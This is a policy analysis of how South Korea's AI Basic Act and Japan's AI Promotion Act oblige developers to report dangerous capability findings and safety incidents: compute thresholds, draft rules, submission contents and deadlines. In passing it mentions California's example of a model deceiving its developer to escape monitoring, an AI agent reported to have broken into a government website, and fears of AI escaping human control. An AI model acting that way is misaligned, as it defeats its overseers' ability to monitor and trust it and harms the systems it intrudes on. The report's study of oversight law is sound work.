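# Reporting obligations in South Korea's AI Basic Act and Japan's AI Promotion Act

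## The two laws and what it means to report a capability

South Korea's AI Basic Act and Japan's AI Promotion Act are their countries' first general laws on artificial intelligence (AI). Japan's took effect in mid-2025 and South Korea's on 22 January 2026. Both laws are mostly about building up an AI industry through national plans, research support and the training of specialists. A smaller part of each deals with risk, and that part largely determines how much each government can learn about what the most powerful AI systems can do.

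Companies that train large AI models test them before release, partly to find dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a weapon. If a company finds one, does the South Korean or Japanese government find out?

In South Korea, a developer must send safety results to a ministry only if its model took an enormous amount of computation to train, uses state-of-the-art technology and poses a risk of broad and serious effects on people's lives, safety and basic rights. Under Japan's Act, the government can ask companies for information. Companies have a general duty to cooperate but face no penalty if they don't, and they don't have to send anything unprompted.

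### Findings and incidents, filings and requests

A *capability finding* is evidence, usually from a developer's own tests, that an AI system can do something dangerous or unexpected, whether or not anyone has come to harm. A *safety incident* is an event in which an AI system has caused harm or a risk has materialised. Similarly, a carmaker has a finding when its engineers discover on a test track that the brakes fade, and an incident when a customer's car runs off the road as a result. The finding usually comes first, while the developer can still delay a release or add safeguards. Outsiders are also much less likely to learn of a finding, because test results sit in a company's files, whereas accidents tend to have witnesses.

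South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT), which administers the AI Basic Act, makes nearly the same distinction in its 2026 draft rules. BSA, a software industry association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, set out the draft's definitions in its comments to the ministry (BSA, 2026). "Risk" is the possibility of harm to life, bodily safety or basic rights, and how severe that harm could be. An "AI-related safety incident" is a case in which a malfunction or similar cause leads to such harm or seriously endangers public safety. A worrying test result is therefore evidence of a risk, but not normally an incident. BSA wants MSIT to limit incidents to concrete harm such as death, serious injury or major property damage, which would make test results even less likely to count.

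A law could draw the line between a finding and an incident elsewhere. In California, as BSA notes, a "critical safety incident" includes some cases in which nobody gets hurt. One such case is when a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, outside any test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Much of what a South Korean or Japanese official would call a finding could count as an incident there.

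The other distinction is whether the government has to ask for the information. A *filing duty* is a legal duty to send information to government without being asked, such as the duty to file an income tax return every year. A *request for information* starts with the government, as when a tax inspector asks for the receipts behind a deduction. Some requests carry a penalty for not answering, while others, like a town council's questionnaire about bus routes, do not.

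This matters more for capability findings than for incidents. An official who reads about an accident in the newspaper knows what to ask and whom, but the developer may be the only party that knows about a test result, and an official who has never heard of it has no particular reason to ask. A broad standing request ("send us any dangerous results each quarter") would solve this problem if companies answered it fully. A filing duty also has gaps, because it covers only the companies and information that the law specifies.

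### How South Korea's Act came about

The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, during the crisis over President Yoon Suk Yeol's declaration of martial law. Choi reports in *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* that the act merged 19 bills and had overwhelming support from both main parties. The government promulgated it on 21 January 2025, and it came into force on 22 January 2026 after a year for preparation. Lawmakers had started with an approach close to the European Union's, a single law across all sectors. In *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, Park (2026) traces that choice partly to the institutional incentives of the leading regulatory agency.

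The Assembly amended the Act before it took effect. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), a note from a Seoul law firm, dates the vote to 30 December 2025 and promulgation to 20 January 2026. Some provisions applied from 22 January and the rest from 21 July 2026. The amendments cover matters such as preference for AI products in public procurement, help with the cost of using AI, venture funding and corporate research institutes. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, a legal guide, also lists a definition of training data and stronger protection for vulnerable groups in impact assessments.

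The amendments appear to have left the reporting duties unchanged. Neither law firm lists any change to them. In the official English contents list from the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026), the new articles are all in the chapter on industry, while the safety duty (Article 32) and the articles on investigations and fines are in the same place as before. A contents list cannot prove that the wording is the same, but BSA, writing on 24 August 2026, a month after the last amendments took effect, still describes a duty to submit results to the minister under the same three conditions.

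More changes may follow. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) lists nine amendment bills from 22 June to 3 August 2026, all pending when the article appeared on 7 August. One, from ten lawmakers led by Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party, would let the state designate and manage high-risk AI models that threaten national security or public safety. Its sponsors argue that the present Act lacks an adequate safety regime for such models.

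### How Japan's Act came about

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025. The government promulgated it on 4 June as Act No. 53 of that year, and most of it took effect that day. The chapters on a national AI plan and on the AI Strategy Headquarters, a cabinet body under the Prime Minister, were to take effect on a date set by Cabinet Order, within three months of promulgation (by early September 2025).

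Japan's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology* (Japanese Law Translation, 2025) has 28 articles and a few supplementary provisions. Nearly all of them concern what the state is to do. They contain no compute threshold, filing duty or fine. However, the government must review how the Act is working in light of international trends and take further measures if it finds them necessary.

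### Why both governments put promotion first

The purpose clause of South Korea's AI Basic Act puts the protection of human rights and dignity alongside national competitiveness, according to CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). In a statement reported by Asia Business Daily, MSIT described the law as "focused more on industrial promotion than regulation". The government's plan for 2026 to 2028, 국가인공지능전략위원회's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), gives the economic reasoning. It describes AI as the key means of new growth at a moment that will decide whether the economy recovers its momentum, and sets the goal of making South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers.

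The government intended the safety rules to play a limited role from the start. In ZDNet Korea's *글로벌진출 위해 AI신뢰 갖춰야...정부, 기업 지원하겠다*, Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung compared the Act's trust provisions to a car's brakes, meant only for cases where people's lives or basic rights might be at stake. He presented the safety duty as preparation for superintelligent AI, which in his view no company had yet reached in January 2026. Kim Kyeong-man, the deputy minister for AI policy, told reporters that month that "the goal is not to stop AI development through regulation", The Korea Herald reported. If the ministry wrote the duty for a future emergency, it is unsurprising that the duty is an awkward way to report what developers find today.

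*South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026) describes companies that find the Act too burdensome and civil society groups that find it too weak. Lee cites a December 2025 survey in which 98% of 101 local AI start-ups did not feel ready to comply. She also reports the criticism that the Act's assessments and paperwork focus on process, with little regard for whether the resulting systems are safe.

The South Korean government has not softened its position as calls to slow AI development have spread. On 18 September 2026, Seoul Shinmun's *생명·안전 침해 땐 ‘AI 책임’ 부과… “한국, 속도 늦출 여유 없다”* reported that Science Minister Bae Kyung-hoon had said the country was in no position to slow down and had spoken of responsibility instead. The practical step in the article is a revision of the guidelines on *high-impact AI*, meaning AI in listed fields such as health care or hiring that may seriously affect people's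 lives, safety or rights. The Act covers high-impact AI separately from the safety duty.

Japan's government started from a different worry, that the country was "lagging behind in AI development and use", as it wrote in Japanese Law Translation's *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization*. The outline also says that many citizens were concerned about AI. The government wanted a law that would promote innovation while reducing risk, alongside the criminal code and industry-specific laws, and it aimed to make Japan "the friendliest country to develop and utilize AI". The misuses the Act names are crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement. A catch-all phrase about harm to citizens' daily lives is probably wide enough to cover a model with dangerous abilities, but the Act does not mention such models.

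### Which Korean rules bind

A company in Japan can read the whole AI Promotion Act in half an hour. South Korea's AI Basic Act is supplemented by lower-level documents, which do not all have the same legal force.

| Layer | Who issues it | Does it bind? | Its part in the safety duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | National Assembly | Yes | Creates the duty, including the submission of results |
| Enforcement Decree | President | Yes | Sets the compute threshold |
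| Notice | MSIT | Yes, once final | Would lay down how to comply and how to report incidents |
| Guideline | MSIT and public agencies | No | Explains how the ministry expects companies to comply |

The rules under the Act have come late. According to Lee, MSIT missed its June 2025 target for a draft Enforcement Decree and published one that September. The final version came out on 21 January 2026, one day before it took effect. The Notice on the safety duty was still a draft when BSA commented on it in late August 2026. BSA asked MSIT to delay the Notice until the ministry's study group on reforming the Act, launched in March 2026, finishes its work.

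Until the Notice is final, a covered developer is legally required to submit results, but much of the practical detail is in guidelines. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, which discusses the drafts, describes the guidelines as "non-binding but … intended to shape implementation". Departing from a guideline does not in itself break the law, but the ministry wrote the guidelines and may interpret the Act in line with them.

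### Who could receive a finding

In South Korea, the safety results go to the Minister of Science and ICT. The Act gives a legal basis to the Korean AI Safety Institute (Korean AISI), a public body that has studied AI risks since November 2024, but the results are not filed with it. Other agencies might learn of a finding through work in their own fields. DLA Piper expects the Personal Information Protection Commission, the Korea Media Communications Commission and the Korea Fair Trade Commission to keep handling AI cases that involve privacy, communications and competition. The National AI Strategy Committee, which the President chairs, deliberates on policy.

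Companies unsure of their obligations can also ask a help desk, which the Korea Software Industry Association runs on MSIT's behalf, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. A developer might well describe a troubling model there when seeking advice, but nothing in that guide suggests that such a question counts as a filing.

Japan's Act names no recipient for company reports because it doesn't require companies to file any. It makes "the national government" as a whole responsible for gathering information. Any reports would most likely go to the AI Strategy Headquarters, which includes every cabinet minister, or to the Cabinet Office, which provides its staff support. A company could also approach the ministry that oversees its industry, or the Japanese AI Safety Institute (Japanese AISI), a public body that the Act does not mention.

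### What training compute measures

South Korea's safety duty depends first on *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. During training, computers repeatedly run data through the model, compare its output with the desired result and adjust its internal values. These steps consist of simple arithmetic, mostly multiplication and addition, and each operation counts as one floating-point operation, or FLOP.

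The threshold is 10^26 FLOP, a one followed by 26 zeros. A chip that performed a thousand trillion (10^15) operations every second would need more than 3,000 years to reach it. Ten thousand such chips, running continuously, would need about 116 days.

The number is the total count of operations used in training, so even a slow cluster can cross South Korea's threshold if it trains a model for long enough. Published accounts often get this wrong. Both Asia Business Daily and Lee explain FLOPs as operations "per second", which is a measure of how fast a computer runs.

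Regulators like compute as a test because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and no one has to agree on which abilities are dangerous. But compute is an imperfect guide to ability. A smaller model trained on specialised biology data could have a dangerous skill that a larger general model lacks, and a finding about that skill would fall outside the safety duty. According to Asia Business Daily, MSIT considered the thresholds in EU and Californian law when it chose its figure, and has indicated that it may adjust it. BSA expects the study group to consider whether cumulative compute is still the right test.

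## Deciding whether a model falls under South Korea's safety duty

A model that took more than 10^26 FLOP to train does not automatically fall under South Korea's safety duty. The Enforcement Decree sets three conditions, and an AI system has to meet all of them, as ZDNet Korea explained in November 2026:

1. The cumulative compute that went into training it is at least 10^26 FLOP.
2. It applies "state-of-the-art AI technology" (최첨단 AI 기술).
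3. It may have "broad and serious effects" on people's lives, bodily safety and basic rights.

A developer can check the first condition with a calculator. The other two are matters of judgement.

A model that is state of the art in January may be ordinary by December without having become any safer, and on a literal reading the duty could then stop applying to it. The condition also refers to AI that a company has "built and operated" with state-of-the-art technology, in the wording that BSA quotes. A model that a developer is still testing in-house has been built, but it is debatable whether anyone is operating it yet. Developers make many of their capability findings at this stage.

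The third condition is about risk, so a model can meet it before anyone is harmed. The possible effects must be both broad and serious. A model that helps a thief guess one person's password probably doesn't qualify, but one that can take over a power grid's control systems probably does. A developer would normally discover the second ability through its own tests, so a test result can bring a model under the duty.

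Short summaries of the third condition can mislead by leaving out life and bodily safety. The International Trade Administration, a US government agency, mentions only a "potential broad impact on fundamental rights", and ZDNet Korea's report of MSIT's announcement on 21 January 2026 has the same omission. A developer whose model could help someone make a weapon should therefore work from the full wording.

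### Where to find the test

The test is in the final Enforcement Decree, which Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* (2026) lists as Presidential Decree No. 36053.

Older commentary cites an outdated article number for the safety test. An article by lawyers at the Seoul firm Lee & Ko, published by Chambers (2025), places the test in Article 23(1) of the September 2025 draft, but Article 23 of the final Decree covers transparency, as Shin & Kim note. In the draft, the test came straight after the transparency article, Article 22, so it is probably now in Article 24.

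The September draft specified only the compute threshold and left the minister to announce the other criteria, taking into account the level of AI technology and the degree of risk. The final Decree specifies all three conditions. This gives developers some stability, because the government would have to amend the Decree to change them, but the ministry still has plenty of room to interpret "state-of-the-art" and "serious".

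### Estimating the compute

Developers and outside researchers commonly estimate training compute with a rule of thumb:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the internal values that training adjusts. Tokens are the words or parts of words that the model processes. For each token, the computer performs about six operations per parameter during training, with about two to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters.

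For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 6 × (7×10^10) × (1.5×10^13) = 6.3×10^24 FLOP, about a sixteenth of the 10^26 FLOP threshold. For a model with 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, it gives 6 × 10^12 × (2×10^13) = 1.2×10^26 FLOP, 20% above the threshold.

Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which have many groups of parameters but use only some of them for any one token, so the formula should count only these active parameters. For example, A.X K1, a large Korean model from the telecoms company SK Telecom, has 519 billion parameters, of which 33 billion are active, and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens, according to the company. This gives roughly 2×10^24 FLOP, a fiftieth of the threshold. Mistakenly counting all the parameters would give about 3.1×10^25 FLOP, still less than a third of the threshold.

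| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Share of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A.X K1 | 33 billion | about 10 trillion | 2.0×10^24 FLOP | 2% |
| Invented mid-sized model | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3×10^24 FLOP | 6% |
| Invented very large model | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2×10^26 FLOP | 120% |

The formula is good enough for models as far from the threshold as A.X K1, but not for models close to the threshold, because it covers only the main training run and MSIT's draft Notice would count more than that.

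### What the draft Notice would count

Article 3(2) of the draft Notice, as BSA quotes it, counts "all training-related computation, including data preprocessing and fine-tuning". Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing model, for example to answer medical questions. Data preprocessing means preparing the training text, which developers increasingly do with other AI models.

Compute used for preprocessing could push a model over the threshold. Suppose a company trains a model with 1 trillion active parameters on 16 trillion tokens. The main run takes 9.6×10^25 FLOP, just under the threshold. Before that run, the company used a smaller model with 150 billion parameters to filter poor text out of 20 trillion tokens. Filtering takes about two operations per parameter per token, so it adds 6×10^24 FLOP. The total is 1.02×10^26 FLOP, so on a plain reading of the draft, the new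 model meets the first condition.

The draft also lets a developer exclude from the total any computation that "did not substantially contribute to an actual improvement in AI performance." A failed training run that the company discarded would likely qualify. For example, a company that used 1.2×10^26 FLOP in total, including 2.5×10^25 on a failed run, could report 9.5×10^25 and stay below the threshold.

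Other cases are harder to classify. A failed run may teach engineers something that makes the next run succeed. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests makes it safer, but arguably no better at its tasks. BSA objects that the draft doesn't explain what a substantial contribution is. This is also a problem for the government, because developers do their own accounting and those near the threshold have an obvious reason to interpret the exception broadly.

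BSA also points out that neither the Act nor the draft makes clear whether the duty applies to AI models or AI systems. A model is the underlying technology, while a system combines one or more models with other components for a particular use. One language model may be part of hundreds of systems, such as translation apps and chatbots. Compute is a property of the model, but the risk to life may depend on the system. The same model could be harmless in a translation app and dangerous in a program that controls a chemical plant.

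BSA wants MSIT to apply the duty to models. That would probably also help the government learn what developers find out about a model's capabilities, because developers run many of their tests for dangerous abilities before anyone has built a product around the model. If the duty applied only to finished systems, a developer could argue that a worrying result from testing the model alone was not yet relevant.

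### When a second company brings a model into scope

A company that substantially modifies an AI model can take it over the threshold for the safety duty, even if another company trained the model from scratch. Article 3(1)2 of the draft then places the whole duty on the company that modified it.

Suppose Company A trains a base model with 9×10^25 FLOP and releases it. Company B then uses another 1.5×10^25 FLOP to train it further. The total is 1.05×10^26 FLOP, so the modified model meets the compute condition. If it also meets the other two conditions, Company B has to identify, assess and reduce risks over the model's whole life cycle, including Company A's training. Company A has no duties under Article 32 because its model is below the threshold.

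BSA objects to this because Company B would have to document risks that come from the base model, even though it may never have seen that model's training data, design, test results or known weaknesses. BSA proposes limiting Company B's duty to the risks that its own changes create. It also asks MSIT not to hold Company A automatically responsible for what Company B does later.

BSA's proposal is fair to Company B, but it would leave a gap. If Company A's tests showed that the base model could help someone design a pathogen, Company A would have no duty to report this because its model is too small. Under the draft, Company B would at least have to look for such a risk, though it would start with little information. Under BSA's proposal, Company B could ignore any ability the model had before Company B started work on it, so neither company would have to report the finding. Requiring Company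 A to pass its test results to Company B would deal with both problems, but BSA doesn't propose this.

As far as compute goes, BSA's worry that companies won't know which activities trigger the duty seems exaggerated. BSA describes fine-tuning as routine, but Company B's extra 1.5×10^25 FLOP would be an enormous project. If Company A's model has 1 trillion active parameters, that is enough compute to train it on another 2.5 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning the same model on a billion tokens would take about 6×10^21 FLOP, and Company B would have to do that more than 1,600 times to close the gap between 9×10^25 and 10^26 FLOP.

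BSA's worry is more convincing for models that are already over the compute threshold but fail one of the other conditions. Suppose a model took 1.2×10^26 FLOP to train and its developer reasonably concluded that it posed no broad and serious risk. Another company then fine-tunes it on specialised data about viruses. The extra compute is trivial, but the modified model may now meet the third condition. The second company would take on the whole duty if its change counted as "substantial", a word the draft leaves undefined. The duty would apply if MSIT measured the change by what the model can do, but not if it measured the change by compute.

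### MSIT's statement that no model qualified

In the week the Act took effect, the South Korean government told journalists that the safety duty applied to no existing model. The Korea Herald reported that officials believed none met the criteria "either in Korea or abroad". Kyunghyang Shinmun's *22일 세계 첫 ‘AI 기본법’ 전면 시행…‘미완의 출발’*, published the same week, also attributes to the government the view that no model in the world met the criteria. ZDNet Korea's report of 22 January gives a narrower version, that no *domestic* model did.

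The narrower version is easy to believe because A.X K1 is so far below the threshold, but the worldwide version is much harder to believe. Outside estimates put the training compute of xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. Such estimates rest on indirect evidence and can be far off, but this one would have to be five times too high for Grok 4 to fall below the threshold.

If the estimate is roughly right, either one of the other two conditions excluded Grok 4 or the ministry was wrong about its compute. The reports don't show which. Kyunghyang Shinmun mentions the 10^26 figure, adds that there are other conditions, and then reports that no model reaches "this standard", which could mean the compute threshold or the whole test.

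The second condition is an unlikely explanation if "state-of-the-art" has its ordinary meaning, because some model is always the state of the art. If newer models had overtaken Grok 4 by January 2026, they would have been the state of the art instead. The condition could exclude every model in the world only if MSIT meant a more absolute standard, such as a level of technology that no one had yet reached.

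The third condition is the most likely explanation, though the evidence is indirect. Kyunghyang Shinmun describes the duty as a precaution against highly advanced AI escaping human control and seriously harming society. Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung similarly said, also in January, that the duty was meant to prepare for superintelligent AI. Officials who had that scenario in mind may have thought no existing model posed a broad and serious enough risk, however much compute had gone into it.

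MSIT could easily correct a mistake about compute by asking xAI for the figure. A very demanding reading of the third condition would be a bigger obstacle to reporting. Under that reading, a developer could find that its model can carry out serious cyberattacks and still conclude that the duty does not apply, because the model falls short of a superintelligence that escapes human control.

### Who decides

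The developer is the first to decide whether its model is covered, since it must know this before it can comply. According to *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), a report by the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, the Act lets a company ask MSIT to confirm whether a system is high-impact AI, and the September 2025 draft of the Decree gave the ministry 30 days to answer. The report describes no such procedure for the safety duty.

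ZDNet Korea reported that the government's help desk gives confidential and anonymous advice. Officials could therefore hear about a troubling model through the desk without learning whose it is.

MSIT could later disagree with a developer's conclusion and open a fact-finding investigation, but it has said it will hold off on such investigations for at least the first year, apart from exceptional cases such as deaths or grave human rights violations. For now, a developer that decides its model poses no broad and serious risk can send the ministry nothing, so the ministry would need another source of information to know there was a decision to question.

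It is unclear whether MSIT still thinks that no model qualifies. BSA's comments of August 2026 and ZDNet Korea's article of November both describe the test without naming a covered model or reporting a new view. But the January statement does not cover models released later, and the risks have become harder to dismiss. According to the November article, OpenAI told the Australian government in September that an AI agent had broken into a government website. One break-in falls far short of broad and serious effects on people's lives, but an agent that can get into one government's systems may be able to get into others.

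The conditions in the Decree are binding and apply to each new model. The January statement was a remark to journalists about the models of the time, so a developer would be unwise to treat it as an exemption.

### Objections to measuring compute

ITIF wants the National Assembly to remove compute from Article 32. It objects mainly that compute measures the resources a developer used in training and indicates little about what happens when people use the model. It cites Stanford researchers who found that compute doesn't reliably predict a model's abilities or risks. It also argues that different kinds of AI need very different amounts of compute, so a threshold suited to language models could miss a powerful vision model, while a lower one would cover many harmless systems.

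ITIF adds that small adjustments after the main training run can greatly increase a model's impact for little extra compute, and that technical progress will make any fixed compute threshold obsolete. Faster chips make it cheaper to reach 10^26 FLOP, so more models will cross the threshold. But more efficient algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less compute, so some dangerous models will stay below it. The second effect is the greater concern for a government that wants to know about dangerous abilities.

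Industry sources made a related complaint to ZDNet Korea when the Act took effect. One said that a model above 10^26 FLOP is not necessarily dangerous to society. Another said that companies did not know how the government would judge risk, and that it was rash to call a powerful AI service dangerous merely because it was good at making deepfakes. The second source warned that companies could lose the will to develop such models without clear criteria.

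MSIT replied that the threshold was one means of preparing for future risks and not an absolute criterion. This reasonably answers the complaint about harmless large models, because the other two conditions can exclude them from the duty. But it doesn't address dangerous models below the threshold, which stay outside the duty whatever their developers find.

ITIF proposes instead that the Korean AISI test AI systems after their release. The institute would examine systems in fields such as health care and finance, track failures and publish its findings. This would give officials their own evidence and might reveal problems that appear only in real use, but usually after the public had access to the model. ITIF's plan also has no equivalent of the duty to submit results, so developers could keep what they discovered before release to themselves. Testing by the institute would work better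 alongside a filing duty than in place of one.

### The campaign for a lower threshold

South Korea's National Human Rights Commission worried instead that the duty would cover too little. In December 2025 it called on MSIT to lower the threshold to 10^25 FLOP because no model in the country reached 10^26. A group of Korean unions, lawyers' associations and digital rights organisations supported the demand in *The government must accept the National Human Rights Commission of Korea’s recommendations*, arguing that the draft Decree reflected industry's interests and had done little for the people AI affects.

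MSIT kept the threshold at 10^26. On 24 December, two days after the public comment period ended, the ministry announced that it would finalise the Decree largely as drafted, according to Yoo (2025), in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*. The comments had covered the safety duty, among other subjects. MSIT also rejected opposing calls to suspend the Act's obligations, though it promised to be flexible and to hold off on fines for a time.

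A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have made less difference to Korean companies than either side might expect. By the rule of thumb, A.X K1 would still be at only a fifth of the threshold, and the hypothetical 70-billion-parameter model, at 6.3×10^24 FLOP, would also fall short. The change would mainly have brought in large foreign models. It would also have helped in the example of Companies A and B, because the base model, at 9×10^25 FLOP, would have met the compute condition from the start, and Company A could have had to submit its own results.

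The case for lowering the compute threshold assumes that the threshold is what keeps models outside the safety duty. If MSIT excluded Grok 4 because it saw no broad and serious risk, a lower threshold would change very little, since officials would presumably take the same view of smaller models. The Commission's proposal addressed the compute threshold, which is the only numerical condition. A clearer account of what counts as a broad and serious risk, with examples of test results that would qualify, might bring the ministry more findings than a tenfold cut in the threshold.

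MSIT's study group on reforming the Act may reconsider these questions. BSA, which takes part in the group, expects it to discuss the compute test, whether the duty should apply to models or systems, and which companies should bear the duty.

Kim Sung-won's pending bill would instead let the state designate a high-risk model of any size. According to 안, its sponsors argue that the current Act has only general rules on high-impact AI. Article 32, however, was supposed to deal with at least some high-risk models. Before designating a model under the bill, officials would have to learn that it was dangerous, usually from the developer if the model was unreleased.

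## What a covered developer must send to the Korean ministry, and when

Once an AI system falls under the safety duty, its developer must send the Minister of Science and ICT the results of its safety work. The ministry's draft Notice would add a separate channel for safety incidents, with a first report due within 24 hours. Developers are much more likely to report a capability finding through the regular submission, because they must look for risks even if nobody has been harmed. The public knows far less about the regular submission than about the incident reports.

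### The work behind the submission

Article 32 requires a covered developer to identify, assess and reduce risks over the AI system's whole life cycle, which, as BSA points out, includes development and training. The developer must also set up a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. It must then submit the results to the minister.

Suppose a developer tests a new model on a simulated water treatment plant, and the model breaks into the plant's controls in 7 of 10 attempts. The developer has identified a risk. To assess it, the engineers ask how likely someone is to use the model this way and how badly people would suffer, the two elements of risk in the draft Notice's definition. They then reduce the risk, perhaps by training the model to refuse such requests and by watching for suspicious accounts. When they repeat the test, the model succeeds in 1 of 10 attempts.

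The incident system mainly covers what happens once people are using the model. Someone has to watch for signs of harm, know whom to call at night and be able to switch the model off. A company can describe all this in detail without revealing anything about what its model can do, so a submission that focused on the incident system and covered the tests only briefly would be of little help to an official interested in capabilities.

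### What the submission contains

MSIT released a guideline on the safety duty on 22 January 2026, the day the Act took effect. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Information and Communication Technology adopted guidelines*, the guideline explains how to decide which systems and companies the duty covers, how to identify, evaluate, reduce and keep monitoring risks, what to do in an incident, and how to submit the results. The ministry can revise the guideline as the technology and its risks change.

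"Results" here seems to mean the results of carrying out the required measures, not just test results, as the English word might suggest. That is the meaning of 이행 결과, the Korean phrase ZDNet Korea uses, and the law firm Cooley similarly writes that companies report "implementation outcomes". It is unclear from either phrase how much of the evidence a developer has to include, so the developer in the water plant example could write at least three very different submissions.

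| Type of submission | What the developer might write | What the ministry would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Description of procedures | We assess risks before each release under a written procedure. | The company has a procedure |
| Summary of risks | We found a serious risk of attacks on water supplies and reduced it to an acceptable level. | What the danger is, but not how capable the model is |
| Test results | The model broke into a simulated plant in 7 of 10 attempts, and in 1 of 10 after we added safeguards. | What the model can do and how much the safeguards help |

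A summary of the developer's findings fits the wording much better than a description of its procedures, which probably isn't enough. The developer has to identify and assess risks, and identifying risks results in a list of them. Neither Digital Policy Alert nor BSA mentions a requirement to attach test scores, the testers' prompts or records of the model's answers, and BSA would have had good reason to object to one.

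In the Korean edition of its 2025 report, published before the Act took effect, ITIF argues that the Act's process-based reporting duties will probably add to companies' administrative burden without making them more accountable. This would be a fair criticism of the safety duty if MSIT accepted descriptions of procedures, but a much weaker one if it required test results, because officials could compare those between models and notice when a new one was far more capable than the last.

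### Would a dangerous test result have to appear?

If a test shows that a model can disable a city's water supply, a covered developer would probably have to tell MSIT that the danger exists, but could probably leave out the test result itself. A possible threat to people's lives is a risk under the draft Notice's definition, so the danger belongs among the results of the risk assessment. A submission that did not mention it would be incomplete.

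A developer would have only a weak argument for leaving out a risk because it had fixed the problem before the submission was due. Reducing risks is one of the required measures, and the developer can't report the result without mentioning the risk it reduced. But if it described only the danger that remained after the safeguards, the ministry would never learn of the original 7 in 10. That would be a serious omission, because safeguards can fail, and someone who got hold of the model itself might be able to remove them.

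According to Digital Policy Alert's summary, the guideline covers "reasonably foreseeable risks", but nobody foresaw many of the most important capability findings. A developer could argue that it had no duty to look for an ability no one expected. Once its own test reveals the ability, however, the resulting harm is easy to foresee, so the developer would have to assess it from then on. The word "foreseeable" therefore limits what a developer must test for more than what it must report.

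Companies have some control over what they report because they choose which tests to run. A developer that never tests its model on water plants has no finding to submit, and an official would notice the gap only by knowing which tests to expect. A list of standard tests, with a line in the submission for each one, would make missing tests easier to spot. The guideline could include such a list without any change to the Act, but companies would be free to depart from it, whereas a list in the Notice would bind them.

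### Due dates, updates and confidentiality

The public descriptions of Article 32 don't give a due date for the submission. ZDNet Korea writes only that a company submits the results after setting up its incident system. BSA complains about the deadlines for incident reports but mentions none for the regular submission, so the draft Notice either sets no date or sets one that BSA's members find acceptable.

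A finding's usefulness could depend on when the developer submits it. If a developer tests its model in March, releases it in May and submits its results in December, the public will have used the model for seven months before MSIT learns about the water plant. Submitting the results before release would let officials ask questions while the developer could still add safeguards. The published descriptions of the duty don't suggest that the developer must wait for MSIT's approval before release.

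It is also unclear whether a developer must update its submission. The duty to manage risks lasts for the system's whole life, and people often discover new abilities long after a model's release, sometimes by connecting it to new tools. It would be odd if the developer had to assess those abilities but never report them. The Act's purpose supports an update whenever the developer finds a serious new risk, but these descriptions contain no clear instruction to file one. California's rule is more definite and requires large developers to send a state office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule.

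A submission detailing how a model broke into a water plant would help an attacker, and the developer wouldn't want its competitors to read it either. The descriptions of the guideline and the draft Notice include no special confidentiality rule for submissions, but general law provides some protection. South Korean civil servants must keep official secrets, and the Official Information Disclosure Act lets a ministry withhold business secrets if releasing them would seriously harm a company.

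That protection has an exception for information the public needs to protect life or health from a company's activities. A journalist could argue that the exception covers a dangerous AI capability. MSIT could answer that publishing the details would put people in danger, and it would probably win. But because that isn't certain, a cautious lawyer would advise the developer to send a short summary. A clear promise of confidentiality might get the ministry more detail than a stern demand would. MSIT already promises confidentiality to companies that consult its help desk.

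### Incident reports under the draft Notice

BSA says the draft Notice adds the duty to report incidents. Article 32 itself requires a system for monitoring and responding to incidents. The January guideline covers reporting incidents to outside bodies, but it isn't binding. Until MSIT finalises the Notice, a covered developer appears to have no binding deadline under the Act for reporting an incident.

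A company could also challenge the new duty after the Notice is final. Article 32(3) leaves the detailed methods of compliance to the Notice, and the company might argue that reporting every incident to MSIT is a new obligation rather than a method of meeting an existing one. BSA doesn't raise this objection. MSIT would presumably reply that telling the authorities is a normal part of responding to an incident. MSIT's position seems more natural, but putting the duty in the Act would settle the question.

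Under the draft, an event is a safety incident when, because of a malfunction or similar cause, a risk to life, bodily safety or basic rights actually materialises or serious harm to public safety occurs. Article 8(3) then requires three reports:

1. Within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident, the company reports that it has occurred.
2. Within 7 days of that report, the company reports its first response.
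3. Within 15 days of the first report, the company reports the outcome. This report covers the cause, the extent of the damage, follow-up measures such as removing any remaining risk, and a plan to prevent a recurrence.

Suppose the Notice is in force in March 2027 and a covered AI system helps run a water plant. The system malfunctions and adds far too much chlorine, and several people fall ill. The developer learns of this at 10 a.m. on Monday 8 March and uses the full 24 hours for its first report.

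| Date | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|
| Monday 8 March 2027, 10 a.m. | The developer becomes aware of the incident and the 24 hours begin |
| Tuesday 9 March, 10 a.m. | Report that the incident has occurred |
| Tuesday 16 March | Report the first response |
| Wednesday 24 March | Report the cause, damage, follow-up measures and prevention plan |

Both later deadlines run from the first report. If the developer reported the incident on the afternoon of 8 March, the other reports would be due on 15 and 23 March. A company that reports quickly therefore has a day less to prepare the later reports, which gives it a small but unnecessary reason to wait. MSIT could avoid this by counting all three deadlines from when the company became aware of the incident.

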